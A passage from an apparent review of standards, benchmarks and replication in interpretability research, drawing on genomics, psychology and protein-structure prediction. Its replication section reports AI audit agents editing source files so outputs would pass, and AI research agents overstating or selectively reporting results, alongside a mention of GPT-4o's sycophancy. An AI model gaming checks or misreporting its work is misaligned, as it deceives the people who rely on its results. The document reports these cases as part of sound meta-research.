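Brazma and colleagues called MIAME an informal guide for "cooperative data providers", but the society wrote to journals about it in 2002, and Ball, Brazma and colleagues (2004) reported in *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories* that most major journals required compliance. Much of the data was still on authors' websites in various formats. The society had not at first asked authors to deposit data in a public repository because doing so was then too much work. It now wanted journals to require an accession number, the repository's identifier for a dataset, which an editor can check far more easily than a description of an experiment. Oliver (2003), in *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories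 of Microarray Data*, had announced that one genomics journal would make MIAME mandatory, except for preliminary screens, but would be "less strict" about deposit.

Later checks found many gaps:

- Piwowar (2011), in *Who Shares?*, looked in the two main repositories for data from 11,603 microarray papers. The share with deposited data rose from under 5 per cent in 2001 to 30–35 per cent in 2007–2009, or about 45 per cent after correcting for datasets that the search missed.
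- *A review of journal policies for sharing research data* covered 70 journals. The median share of papers with deposited data was 11 per cent at journals with no policy, 19 per cent at those with a weak one and 29 per cent at those with a strong one.
- Alsheikh-Ali, Qureshi and colleagues (2011), in *Public Availability of Published Research Data in High-Impact Journals*, examined 351 papers that came under a data policy of some kind. Of these, 208 did not fully comply, and missing microarray data was the most common reason.
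- Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues (2009), in *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses*, had two teams try to repeat one analysis from each of 18 papers in *Nature Genetics*. They reproduced two, reproduced six in part and failed with ten, mainly because the data were unavailable.

The rise from under 5 per cent to at least 30 per cent is a real improvement, though easier deposit software probably contributed to it. The comparison between journals does not isolate the effect of policy either, because journals with stronger policies also had higher impact factors.

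Even deposited data could lack essential details. John Quackenbush, who helped to write MIAME, gives an example in *Data reporting standards* (Quackenbush, 2009). A published study had identified a pattern of gene activity that seemed to predict whether breast cancer would spread to the lungs. The published data did not record the tumours' molecular subtypes, so he and a colleague had to infer them from other patterns. They found that the original pattern predicted subtype much better than it predicted spread. Quackenbush thinks that referees often have no time to check such details, and that science rewards the people who develop standards too little.

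MIAME also inspired many similar standards. Quackenbush counted more than 30 reporting standards by 2009, and biologists had started a project to collect and rationalise them. Brazma (2009) noted in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* that the original proposal had well over a thousand citations. More than half of recent microarray papers still did not share their data, so citations are a poor measure of whether people follow a standard.

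One remedy was to build the standard into the forms researchers use to deposit data. According to NCBI's *MIAME and MINSEQE guidelines*, the forms for its Gene Expression Omnibus, one of the two main repositories, closely follow the MIAME checklist, so anyone who supplies all the requested information complies with the standard.

### Psychology's jingles and jangles

Psychologists have names for two ways vocabulary misleads. In the jingle fallacy, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, people assume that two things are the same because they share a name. In the jangle fallacy, which Truman Kelley added in 1927, people assume that two things differ because their names differ.

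Depression scales illustrate the risk of a jingle. Eiko Fried compared seven common scales in 2017 and found 52 different symptoms among them, of which 40 per cent appeared on only one scale. Two studies of "depression" may therefore measure rather different things. "Grit" may be a jangle, since a 2017 meta-analysis by Marcus Credé and colleagues estimated its correlation with conscientiousness, a much older personality trait, at 0.84.

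Psychologists publish thousands of new measures a year and rarely reuse most of them, according to *Psychological Measures Aren't Toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023), which used a catalogue of tests kept by the American Psychological Association. The title refers to an old joke that psychologists treat measures like toothbrushes, because nobody wants to use anyone else's. *A Fragmented Field*, by Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues, used the same catalogue to count both tests and constructs, the mental properties that tests are meant to measure. It found tens of thousands of each over three decades, with little sign of consolidation.

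The Cognitive Atlas, described by Poldrack, Kittur and colleagues in 2011, is a shared online knowledge base for cognitive neuroscience. It is an attempt to bring some order to a field where researchers had been using the same terms for different mental processes and confusing processes with the tasks that measure them. It lists mental concepts and experimental tasks separately, with several hundred entries in each list, and records which comparisons within a task are supposed to measure which concept. In the n-back task, for example, people judge whether each item matches the one shown n items earlier. Comparing a hard version with an easy one is supposed to measure working memory.

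Use of the atlas is mostly voluntary. NeuroVault, a repository of brain maps, asks contributors to choose a task from the atlas's list, while the standard file layout for brain-imaging data recommends an atlas identifier without requiring one. Both label only the task. Researchers can agree that somebody ran an n-back task by reading the instructions, but listing the task as a measure of working memory does not settle the theoretical question of whether it is one.

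Comparing genetics with psychology cannot separate the effect of incentives from the difficulty of the subject matter. Psychologists can become known for naming a new construct, which seems to support the incentive explanation, but they also lack anything like a DNA sequence that would show whether two constructs are the same. Interpretability resembles psychology in both respects.

### Taxonomies of interpretability

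Interpretability also has jingle fallacies, where one term is used for different things. For example, "feature" can mean part of a state in a sparse autoencoder and part of a computation in a transcoder. It has jangle fallacies too, where different terms are used for the same thing. If Stephen Casper is right, "entanglement" and "superposition" are two names for one problem.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to organise the units of analysis. A mediator is any part of a network through which the input affects the output. The paper classifies studies by the mediator they use, from whole layers to neurons to directions in activation space, and by how researchers search for it. It gives readers a common list and compares the strengths and weaknesses of each kind without naming one as best. It recommends more standardised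 evaluation, but also a search for new mediators, which would make the list longer.

Sharkey and colleagues cite that paper among nine recent reviews and among several earlier ways to classify interpretability, but use their own categories. They define mechanistic interpretability as research into the mechanisms that allow a network to generalise. They split its methods into reverse engineering, which starts with parts and looks for their roles, and concept-based work, which starts with a concept and looks for the parts that represent it. The 29 contributors came from many institutions, but according to a note in the review, its views are not necessarily those of any one contributor, so it is weak evidence of a consensus on terms.

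The boundary of mechanistic interpretability had moved again by November 2026. Sharkey and colleagues had counted concept-based work, including probes, as one half of mechanistic interpretability, but Barez and colleagues list concept-based approaches and probing alongside mechanistic methods in their survey of the field. They also divide research into six "orientations", such as pragmatic, ambitious and developmental. Stella Biderman and Mor Geva contributed to both documents, so the change need not reflect rival camps. Each survey probably divides the field to suit its own purpose. Readers can manage this, but it gives them another set of categories to learn.

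Causal abstraction gives researchers a common way to describe different interpretability methods, and Geiger and colleagues have used it to describe many existing ones. Both supporters and critics of those methods now argue in its terms. However, it works with any unit, so two teams could use the same notation, one for neurons and the other for learned directions, and still disagree about the network.

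Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) make the broadest proposal in *The Case for Model Science*. They want researchers who test, explain, steer and adapt models to see themselves as one discipline with four perspectives, called Verify, Explore, Steer and Refine. In their experience, people who study vision models often do not know who does the closest equivalent work on language models. They propose a Wikipedia-style repository where each entry records one finding about one version of a model. A non-profit consortium would run it, independently of any single commercial laboratory.

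Biecek and colleagues recognise that nobody could compare the entries without a shared ontology of model components and behaviours, but they do not supply one. Their list of perspectives has already changed since the 2025 version of the proposal. They also address the objection that integration may be premature and that the separate communities reflect healthy specialisation. They reply that they want shared vocabulary, standards and venues, not a merger, and point to the Society for Neuroscience, which gave anatomists and physiologists a common forum without abolishing either speciality. This example is a good defence of a forum but a weaker one of a shared ontology, which would require people to agree on the components.

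| Proposal | What it does with terms | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues (2024) | Lists the units and compares them | Cited in a later review that uses other divisions |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Sets its own definition of "mechanistic" and sorts methods | Broad authorship, but a later survey draws the boundary elsewhere |
| Causal abstraction | Translates methods and leaves the unit open | Supporters and critics both use it |
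| Biecek and colleagues | Adds four perspectives and asks for an ontology | Too recent to judge |
| Barez and colleagues | Adds six orientations | Too recent to judge |

Unlike the Gene Ontology, which classifies gene functions, most of these proposals classify what researchers do. Even if everyone adopted the same four perspectives or six orientations, a reader still could not tell whether a feature in one study matched a neuron in another.

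### What interpretability has and lacks

Biologists could use sequences to match genes between databases. Interpretability researchers have something similar only within a single released model, where a layer and a number identify each neuron exactly. The entries of a released dictionary also have fixed numbers, but those numbers do not identify the same features in a second dictionary, even one trained on the same data. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, many features appeared in only one of two such dictionaries, and agreed names would not help with those.

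A few users in the field have a practical need for common labels. Neuronpedia, which hosts several kinds of unit and uses a common file format, is the closest equivalent to the founding databases of the Gene Ontology, but it has no comparable group of long-serving curators. AI agents can now reduce the labour by describing neurons in bulk, but someone still has to decide when two descriptions mean the same thing.

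Enforcement would be harder than it was for MIAME. Conferences could require certain information, but a laboratory that publishes on its own site would not have to provide it. Weak rules would probably achieve little, because Vines, Andrew and colleagues (2013) found in *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data* that journals with less stringent policies had archiving rates only very slightly above those of journals with no policy. A form built into a widely used repository might work better, because it would reach company researchers who wanted to share their results there.

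Interpretability is therefore ready for a reporting standard but not for a full vocabulary of learned units. Researchers already know how to report the model version, layer, dictionary release, random seed and kind of intervention. With that information, readers of studies based on Gemma Scope would have known that its autoencoders shared a seed. Researchers could follow the standard without accepting anyone else's ontology, just as microarray researchers did not have to use the same equipment.

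For the units themselves, a repository could borrow two practices from the gene databases. It could label each unit with a type of evidence, so that readers could see whether a feature's description rested on examples of text or on interventions. It could also keep doubtful features, such as those that appear with only one seed, and mark them as doubtful. Curators could then retire units that failed later tests, which would make early agreement less risky than in the coordination game, where groups could become stuck with the wrong ontology. The Gene Ontology's curators routinely retire terms, but they have the authority to change the vocabulary for everyone, and no organisation in interpretability has that yet.

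## Standard benchmarks in other fields and in interpretability

A reporting standard lets readers see what a team did, but not whether its method works better than another team's. Many fields make that comparison with the common-task method. Organisers publish practice data, hide the answers to a separate test, and score all entries by a rule they announce in advance. The US defence research agency DARPA made this standard practice in speech recognition in the 1980s, and most of machine learning later adopted it. Interpretability researchers have built several benchmarks of this kind since 2024.

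### CASP and its hidden answers

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a blind test that biologists have run every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which laboratories can measure with X-rays and other methods. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured or will soon measure, but have not published. Teams receive only each protein's amino acid sequence and must submit a predicted shape before a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements.

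The main score averages the percentages of amino acids predicted to within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. If those percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 98, the prediction scores 82 out of 100. For years the best teams scored around 40 on the hardest proteins. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 overall, and the organisers declared the problem largely solved for single proteins.

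CASP worked because the answers came from experiments that no competitor controlled, and because blind submission stopped teams from adjusting their methods to fit the answers. Regular rounds with new proteins exposed methods that only worked on the old ones. Scoring did not depend on the theory behind a method, so physical simulations, comparisons with similar proteins and neural networks could all compete on one scale. For the same reason, AlphaFold's success did not explain how a protein folds from a loose chain into its final shape.

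Benchmarks also have drawbacks. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, drove progress in image recognition for most of the 2010s. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs by the original procedure. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on these than on the original test set, although their ranking barely changed. Models passed the human score on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, in about a year, and a harder version, SuperGLUE, replaced it. Averages over several tasks can also mislead. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a study in which averaging different subsets of SuperGLUE's tasks substantially changed the models' ranking.

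### Networks with a built-in answer

No experiment reveals the correct explanation of a trained network, so some researchers build networks whose explanation they already know. Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced a benchmark of this kind, InterpBench, in 2024. Researchers choose a circuit, train a network to use it, and check whether an interpretability method can find it.

For *MIB*, a broader benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained one network in this style to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, Mary. Each method ranks the network's connections by importance. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random connection outside it, so guessing scores about 0.5.

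The best method, which uses gradients to quickly estimate the effect of replacing each activation, scored 0.81. Activation patching, which makes every replacement and measures the effect exactly, scored only 0.28. Yet on GPT-2, which learned the same task through ordinary training, activation patching was the best method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran activation patching on too few examples because it is slow. It also tests one connection at a time, so it can misjudge connections whose effects depend on each other.

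A reversal like this makes it hard to know how far results on purpose-built networks apply to ordinary ones. Researchers do not know the mechanism of a network they train normally, but one they force to follow a plan may not resemble the networks they want to explain.

SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, uses artificial activations instead of activations from a real network. Each is the sum of a few of 16,384 known directions, some of them arranged in hierarchies. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on these activations and measure exactly how many directions it recovers. But because the activations are built from directions, the benchmark cannot test whether real networks use neurons or curves instead.

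### RAVEL, SAEBench and an audit

RAVEL, which Jing Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses facts that the model can reproduce correctly. A method has to change one fact about a city without disturbing the others. For example, it might change the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its output for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. Replacing the whole activation for Paris with the one for Tokyo would score well on changing the country but badly on preserving the other facts.

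*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines RAVEL with seven other measures and applies them to more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs. Some measures use text with known labels, such as a person's profession. Others test how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations, or whether a language model can use a feature's description to predict when the feature will be active.

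The ranking of the designs depended on the measure. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and specific features in nested dictionaries, did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity, but they reconstructed activations less accurately than two simpler designs. The oldest design trailed on five measures but was the best at identifying a concept from a single feature when allowed more than 200 active features. Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the measures into one score because any weights would be arbitrary.

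Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, audited it in 2026 and called it the de facto standard for sparse autoencoders. He concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. One tests whether removing the features for one profession damages only the classifier for that profession. Dictionaries often scored worse on it the longer they trained. The other tests whether removing a few features can correct a bias in a classifier, such as relying on gender to guess a profession. On artificial activations, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Both measures were among the five on which Matryoshka autoencoders had done best, so only three of those results are still useful evidence.

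The other measures did not reliably distinguish similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three random seeds each. On nine of the scores, each seed produced a different winner. Rankings on different measures were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08. Even the most reliable measure, which used 113 labelled datasets instead of the original 5, had trouble separating variants of one design.

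Unreliable measures make it easier to publish a new method that is no better than the old ones. Suppose four variants are equally good and a researcher tests them once on eight unrelated measures. A given variant will rank first on at least one measure about 90 per cent of the time, because 1 − (3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.9. A researcher under pressure to report an improvement can therefore usually find a measure that shows one, without being dishonest. This supports the part of the incentive explanation about weak tests, but only for rival designs of the same unit.

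### AxBench and the response to it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with quite different methods, including prompting. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. It tested how well each method could recognise passages that contain a concept (detection) and make the model mention the concept while it answers an unrelated request (steering).

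GPT-4o mini, a language model, wrote the passages containing the concept, so the instructions it was given determined the correct labels. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it incorporated the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low rating lowers the score more than it would lower an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0.

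| Method | Detection (best is 1) | Steering (best is 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept in training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
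| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Linear probes were among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering, which again shows that information in an activation may have little influence on the output. The detection scores are also weak evidence about what the network represents, since a method that only counted how often each word appeared in a passage, without using the network, scored 0.914. The team itself invented ReFT-r1, which steered best apart from prompting and fine-tuning.

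AxBench took its concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. This should have favoured sparse autoencoders, because every concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. But an automated system wrote those labels, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels partly explain the autoencoders' low scores. Choosing features by their performance on examples greatly improved detection but not steering.

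*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), by Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, offers an explanation. Some features respond to a concept in the input, while others make the model produce it. Features of the second kind steer much better, but labels based on the text that activates a feature do not show which kind it is.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) present their results as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They labelled features with the tags that users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, although prompting was still better.

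This result does not overturn the original ranking. In AxBench, a method must handle every concept on the list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which they had found a good feature. Their LoRA figure also came from the old concepts. The new ones were probably easier, since prompting also did better on them. But easier concepts cannot explain the whole improvement, because the features nearly matched prompting at getting the concept into the answer, which they had not done with the old labels.

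AxBench prompted some researchers to look for better ways to choose sparse autoencoder features, and that work continues. Few of them gave up sparse autoencoders because of the benchmark. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour does not give the best steering, and suggests including related features that a dictionary has split apart. The wider loss of enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders had other causes too, including Google DeepMind's disappointing results in its own practical tests.

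### MIB and the 2025 shared task

MIB comes closest to CASP's design. It has fixed tasks, public data for development, and a private test set that researchers can use only by uploading their results to a leaderboard. The tasks are the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. One part of the benchmark also uses RAVEL.

One part compares methods for finding circuits. If m is how strongly a network prefers the correct answer to a particular wrong one, a circuit's faithfulness is

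f = (m of the circuit − m with everything disabled) / (m of the full model − m with everything disabled)

Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John", the disabled model scores them equally, and the circuit scores "Mary" 3 points higher. Then f is 0.75. A circuit that leaves out the parts that raise the score of "John" might score "Mary" 6 points higher, which gives an f of 1.5. That is good if the aim is to find the parts that help the model answer correctly, but bad if the aim is to explain what the model does. MIB therefore reports two scores, each combining results from circuits of many sizes. One rewards high values of f, and the other measures how far f is from 1.

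In 2025 the interpretability workshop BlackboxNLP ran a competition on MIB, to which four teams submitted ten methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Which circuit method did best depended on the score used. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, a method that averages several others scored 2.43 for high faithfulness, against 1.89 for a method that discards connections with inconsistent effects. But the second method was slightly closer to the full model's behaviour, with an average gap of 0.02 rather than 0.03. A third method also had a gap of 0.02 in GPT-2, but on the same task in a small Qwen model its gap was 0.57, not much better than the 0.72 of a random circuit.

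Only four teams took part. Two of them had most of their members in common, and another included two of the organisers, though the private test set limited any advantage this gave them. The averaging method had scores for only 3 of the 11 combinations of task and model. The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, but this was a single small round, whereas CASP became authoritative through regular contests.

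MIB's other part is about causal variables. The organisers propose a simple algorithm, and each method has to find where the network stores one of the algorithm's variables. For addition, the variable is the carried 1. In 17 + 25, the units add to 12, so the algorithm carries a 1 and gives 42. In 30 + 47, it carries nothing. If a method has found the part of the activation that stores the carried 1, copying that part from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

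| Method | Position of the correct option | City's continent | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear map (2025 entry) | 81 | 83 | Not tested |
| Simpler non-linear map (2025 entry) | Not tested | 84 | 53 |
| Trained rotation of the activation | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected coordinates of the activation | 66 | 68 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 58 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 46 | 53 | 35 |

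Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose. But they use "neuron" for any single coordinate of a hidden activation, and most of these tests used the residual stream. Cammarata and Tigges defend a different unit, the activations inside MLP layers, which the published tests did not include. Arora and colleagues' work on circuits showed that this difference can matter a great deal. The MIB result is therefore evidence against SAE features, but it doesn't support neurons in the usual sense.

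SAEBench compared the same two kinds of unit and found the opposite. In a Gemma 2 model that MIB also includes, all of SAEBench's sparse autoencoders beat raw coordinates at recognising concepts. The two findings are compatible because a sparse autoencoder can detect a concept with few units without being a good way to change it. SAEBench tested detection using only a few units, while MIB let a method select many units and then intervened on them.

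### Whether understanding can have a score

Supporters of benchmarks argue that without an agreed score, weak ideas survive because nobody has to compare them with anything. They also argue that a score helps newcomers be heard when a famous laboratory prefers another method. The results above support the first argument. Before AxBench, researchers could present steering with SAE features as a success without comparing it with prompting.

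However, the 2024 essay published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that called the field pre-paradigmatic defended qualitative research, arguing that the field is still working out what to measure. Karvonen and colleagues, who built a benchmark, concede that metrics may not capture insights researchers gain by examining features by hand. Mueller and colleagues describe any benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". In their survey, Barez and colleagues propose evaluating mechanistic claims on five dimensions instead of one.

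Critics also worry that a benchmark may build in one ontology. MIB partly avoids this because its causal-variable part accepts neurons, directions, SAE features and non-linear maps, so a curved representation could also be evaluated. But it has no obvious place for parameter components, which divide weights instead of activations. The circuit part uses the network's own components, which leaves out transcoder features.

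MIB's stronger assumption is that the model uses a particular algorithm. A model that adds using a helix or a bag of heuristics may have no variable for the carried 1. Mueller and colleagues accept this possibility, and in Gemma 2 no method did better than chance at finding the variable. A researcher who correctly concluded that it was absent would get no credit on the leaderboard. A flexible map could score well by computing the variable itself, and Arad and colleagues warn that the non-linear entries in their competition may have done so.

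AxBench accepts a wider range of methods, since it can test anything that detects a concept or changes the output. Even a parameter component could be tested on steering. But AxBench only covers concepts that are either present in a text or absent. The number of characters on a line is a quantity, so the score would not reflect the advantage of describing it as a curve. The winning method, prompting, uses no internal units. AxBench can therefore refute the claim that SAE features are the best way to control a model, but it cannot identify the units the model uses.

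It is partly true that both benchmarks have a built-in ontology, but this does not excuse the poor results of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Both benchmarks accept SAE features, and AxBench's concepts even come from the labels of SAE features.

Potts, who also worked on AxBench, suggests a different kind of test in his reply to sceptics of interpretability. He asks them to judge the field claim by claim and points to cases where analysis improved a model. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a classifier that set a record on ImageNet. He concedes that interpretability has helped less with safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people identified the problem from behavioural evidence, and as far as the public knows, no circuit analysis helped to fix it. Practical tests like these do not favour any unit of analysis, but a method can pass them without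 explaining anything, as prompting did on AxBench.

Organisers could borrow more from CASP by scoring predictions instead of units. Each year they could train and release a new network, then ask teams to predict how its output would change under a secret set of interventions. Teams could get the answers by running the network, so they would have to submit programs that used far less computing power than the network itself. The team that reconciled the accounts of permutation networks applied a similar standard when it asked whether an explanation reduced the computation needed to verify a network's accuracy. Organisers could compare explanations based on neurons, dictionary features and parameter components on one scale, using answers that no team controlled. The winning program might be as hard to read as AlphaFold, so researchers would still have to judge separately whether it helped anyone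 understand the network.

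## Replication and auditing in other fields and in interpretability

Benchmarks compare methods on fixed tasks, but they do not test whether a published result would replicate. Researchers in psychology, brain imaging and consciousness science have all organised large checks of this kind. These checks differ in what they hold fixed, so they can resolve different disagreements.

### A hundred psychology studies

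In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported its attempts to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals. The teams used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to comment on their plans, and recruited enough participants to have a good chance of detecting the reported effect. The main result was statistically significant in 97 per cent of the original studies but only 36 per cent of the replications, and the average effect in the replications was about half as large.

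Critics replied that many of the replications were too small or had strayed from the original methods. A later project, Many Labs 5, tested this on ten studies whose original researchers had raised concerns about the replication plan in advance. Several laboratories repeated each study, some with the disputed plan and some with a revised plan that had passed peer review. *Replications of replications* (Center for Open Science, 2020) reports that the revised plans did not reproduce the original findings either. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the disputed plans and 0.05 with the revised ones.

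Partly because of this work, many psychologists now register their hypotheses and analyses before they collect data, and some journals accept papers based on the plan alone. These reforms make results more reliable, but they do little to clarify muddled concepts. Even if "grit" predicted school grades in every replication, psychologists would still not know whether it differs from conscientiousness.

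### Seventy analyses of one dataset

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team tested nine hypotheses, for example that activity in a certain region increases with the size of the possible gain. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84 per cent of teams reported a significant effect, and for three others only about 6 per cent did. For the remaining five, between 21 and 37 per cent did, so a reader's impression would have depended on which team published.

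Many teams had produced similar intermediate maps of brain activity but reached different verdicts because of later choices, such as the significance threshold. The organisers found more agreement when they combined the maps than when they counted the teams' verdicts. The study strengthened the case for sharing complete maps and for analysing one dataset in several ways. It could not determine which teams were right, because nobody knew the true answer.

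All 70 teams tested the same hypotheses about the same brain regions. Interpretability researchers often start with less agreement, so their conclusions can diverge for the same reasons as the teams' did, and also because they chose different units of analysis.

### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium (2025) brought together supporters of two rival theories of consciousness. Global workspace theory, which Anthropic later used to describe the J-space, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the front of the cortex is central to this. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters expect to find it mainly at the back of the cortex. The two camps agreed in advance on predictions that could count against each theory. Researchers committed to neither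 theory then used three methods to record brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters.

Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity in the front of the cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. Supporters of the other theory had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but they did not. Each theory also passed some of its tests.

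Neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters can usually blame a failed prediction on an extra assumption linking the theory to brain recordings. But each camp now has specific failures on record from tests it had agreed to, so it can't easily say that a rival rigged the tests. This design is the most relevant of the three to interpretability, because the two camps described the brain in different terms and still agreed on measurements that could count against one theory or the other.

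### Rerunning the code

Bai and colleagues ran the largest check of reproducibility in mechanistic interpretability. They built MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that audit research. One agent compares the conclusions with the evidence, a second runs the code, a third tries to repeat the results without seeing the original report, and a fourth tests whether the findings extend to a new model or new data. The team audited 30 research outputs and found at least one failure of reproducibility in 28 of them. In 24, it found a failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that the results did not support.

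AI agents produced 20 of the 30 outputs, by trying to repeat known findings or by investigating open questions, and humans wrote the other ten. Bai and colleagues do not give a separate failure rate for the human-written outputs, but at least eight of them must have had a reproducibility failure, because only two of the 30 outputs had none.

The 93 per cent figure also depends on a strict definition of failure. MechEvalAgent audited each output three times, and a failure in any one run counted. Its reproducibility checklist covers redundant code, so a researcher could fail by copying a block of code instead of writing a function. Checks on code quality failed 60 per cent of the time on average, while checks on whether the results could be repeated failed only 13 per cent. The figure therefore mostly measures broken or untidy code and does not estimate how many findings are false.

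Some failures were more serious. One AI agent wrote that its circuit for the Mary and John sentences "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit kept −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. Another calculated a correlation of 0.66 from the first 20 examples without saying that it had used only those; the correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. One human-written project was missing the code for two of its paper's experiments.

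Three of the paper's authors were the human judges. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 others that the judges had missed. Only one person judged each output, so it is unclear how many of the 51 a second judge would have noticed. Some also depend on definitions; for example, the agents and judges often disagreed about whether repeated code was redundant. The same three people rated the quality of the agents' audits above 4.7 out of 5, so an outside panel would be a useful next step.

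Papers in economics and political science have been checked more thoroughly, and by people outside the original teams. Brodeur, Mikola and Cook (2024), in *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, report on 110 papers from leading journals in those two fields. Over 85 per cent were fully reproducible from the original data and code, though about a quarter contained coding errors. Brodeur and colleagues did not count minor problems such as missing software packages, but MechEvalAgent did, so the gap between the two studies' results exaggerates the difference between the fields. Several leading economics journals also require authors to supply code, and some employ staff to run it.

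Such checks are becoming quick to run. The human judges spent an average of 2.2 hours on each output, and often more than three on human-written projects, whereas MechEvalAgent usually needed less than half an hour for AI-generated work and about an hour for the rest. In early runs, it sometimes edited the source files so that an output would pass, until the team restricted its access. If researchers skip these checks mainly because they take too long, the checks should now spread quickly. If they don't, lack of credit becomes the more likely reason researchers skip them.

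### Results that reproduce and still mislead

Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by disabling the rest of the network. In 2024, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices in how this is done, a problem that perfect code would not have prevented. Researchers can set the other activations to zero, to their average, or to values from another prompt, and they can disable whole components or only the connections between them.

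Suppose a full network scores "Mary" 4 points above "John". A circuit from that network might score "Mary" 3 points above "John" when the rest of the network is set to zero, and 5 points above when the rest is set to its average. A team that used zeros would conclude that the circuit lacks something the model uses to get the right answer, while a team that used averages would conclude that it leaves out parts that push towards the wrong one. Either team could rerun the other's code and get the same number, so rerunning code alone would not show why they disagree. Miller and colleagues released a software library with their critique, which gave them something new to publish alongside the check.

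*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports an attempt to replicate Anthropic's main results on sparse-autoencoder features using open dictionaries for Llama 3.1. The replicators could extract features and use them to steer the model, so the basic findings held. But steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. Anthropic had worked on Claude, so this fragility could come from the method, from Llama or from the particular dictionaries. As with the J-space, outsiders could not tell which without access to the original model.

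### The Second Look fellowship

Second Look Research, a small group that replicates work on AI safety, ran a fellowship in the summer of 2026. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a forum post that appears to set out the plan behind it, expects most replications to find that "everything works", with at most two very minor issues. The plan is to rebuild each experiment from the paper's description, then look for weak baselines or effects that occur in only one family of models. The criteria for choosing a paper include how much other research depends on it and how likely it seems to fail replication. The post argues that bounties for volunteers would not be enough, because even a minimal replication can cost thousands of dollars in computing.

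A commenter doubted that this work was badly needed and asked for an example of a safety paper that had gone unquestioned for too long. The post's author cited a Redwood Research study of adversarial training, whose team later said that parts of their write-up had been misleading. This example is weak support for a new institution, since the original team made the correction. The author's better argument was that successful replications are useful too, because without them researchers have to guess which results they can build on.

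One of the fellowship's replications dealt with models' internal states. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. The word's representation in the activations was stronger when the models were asked to think about it. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports the same effect in 14 open models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The replicators also used a stricter baseline, comparing the word's representation with those of unrelated words instead of with zero. For Google's Gemma models, they had to correct for a few extremely large activations that made the results noisy.

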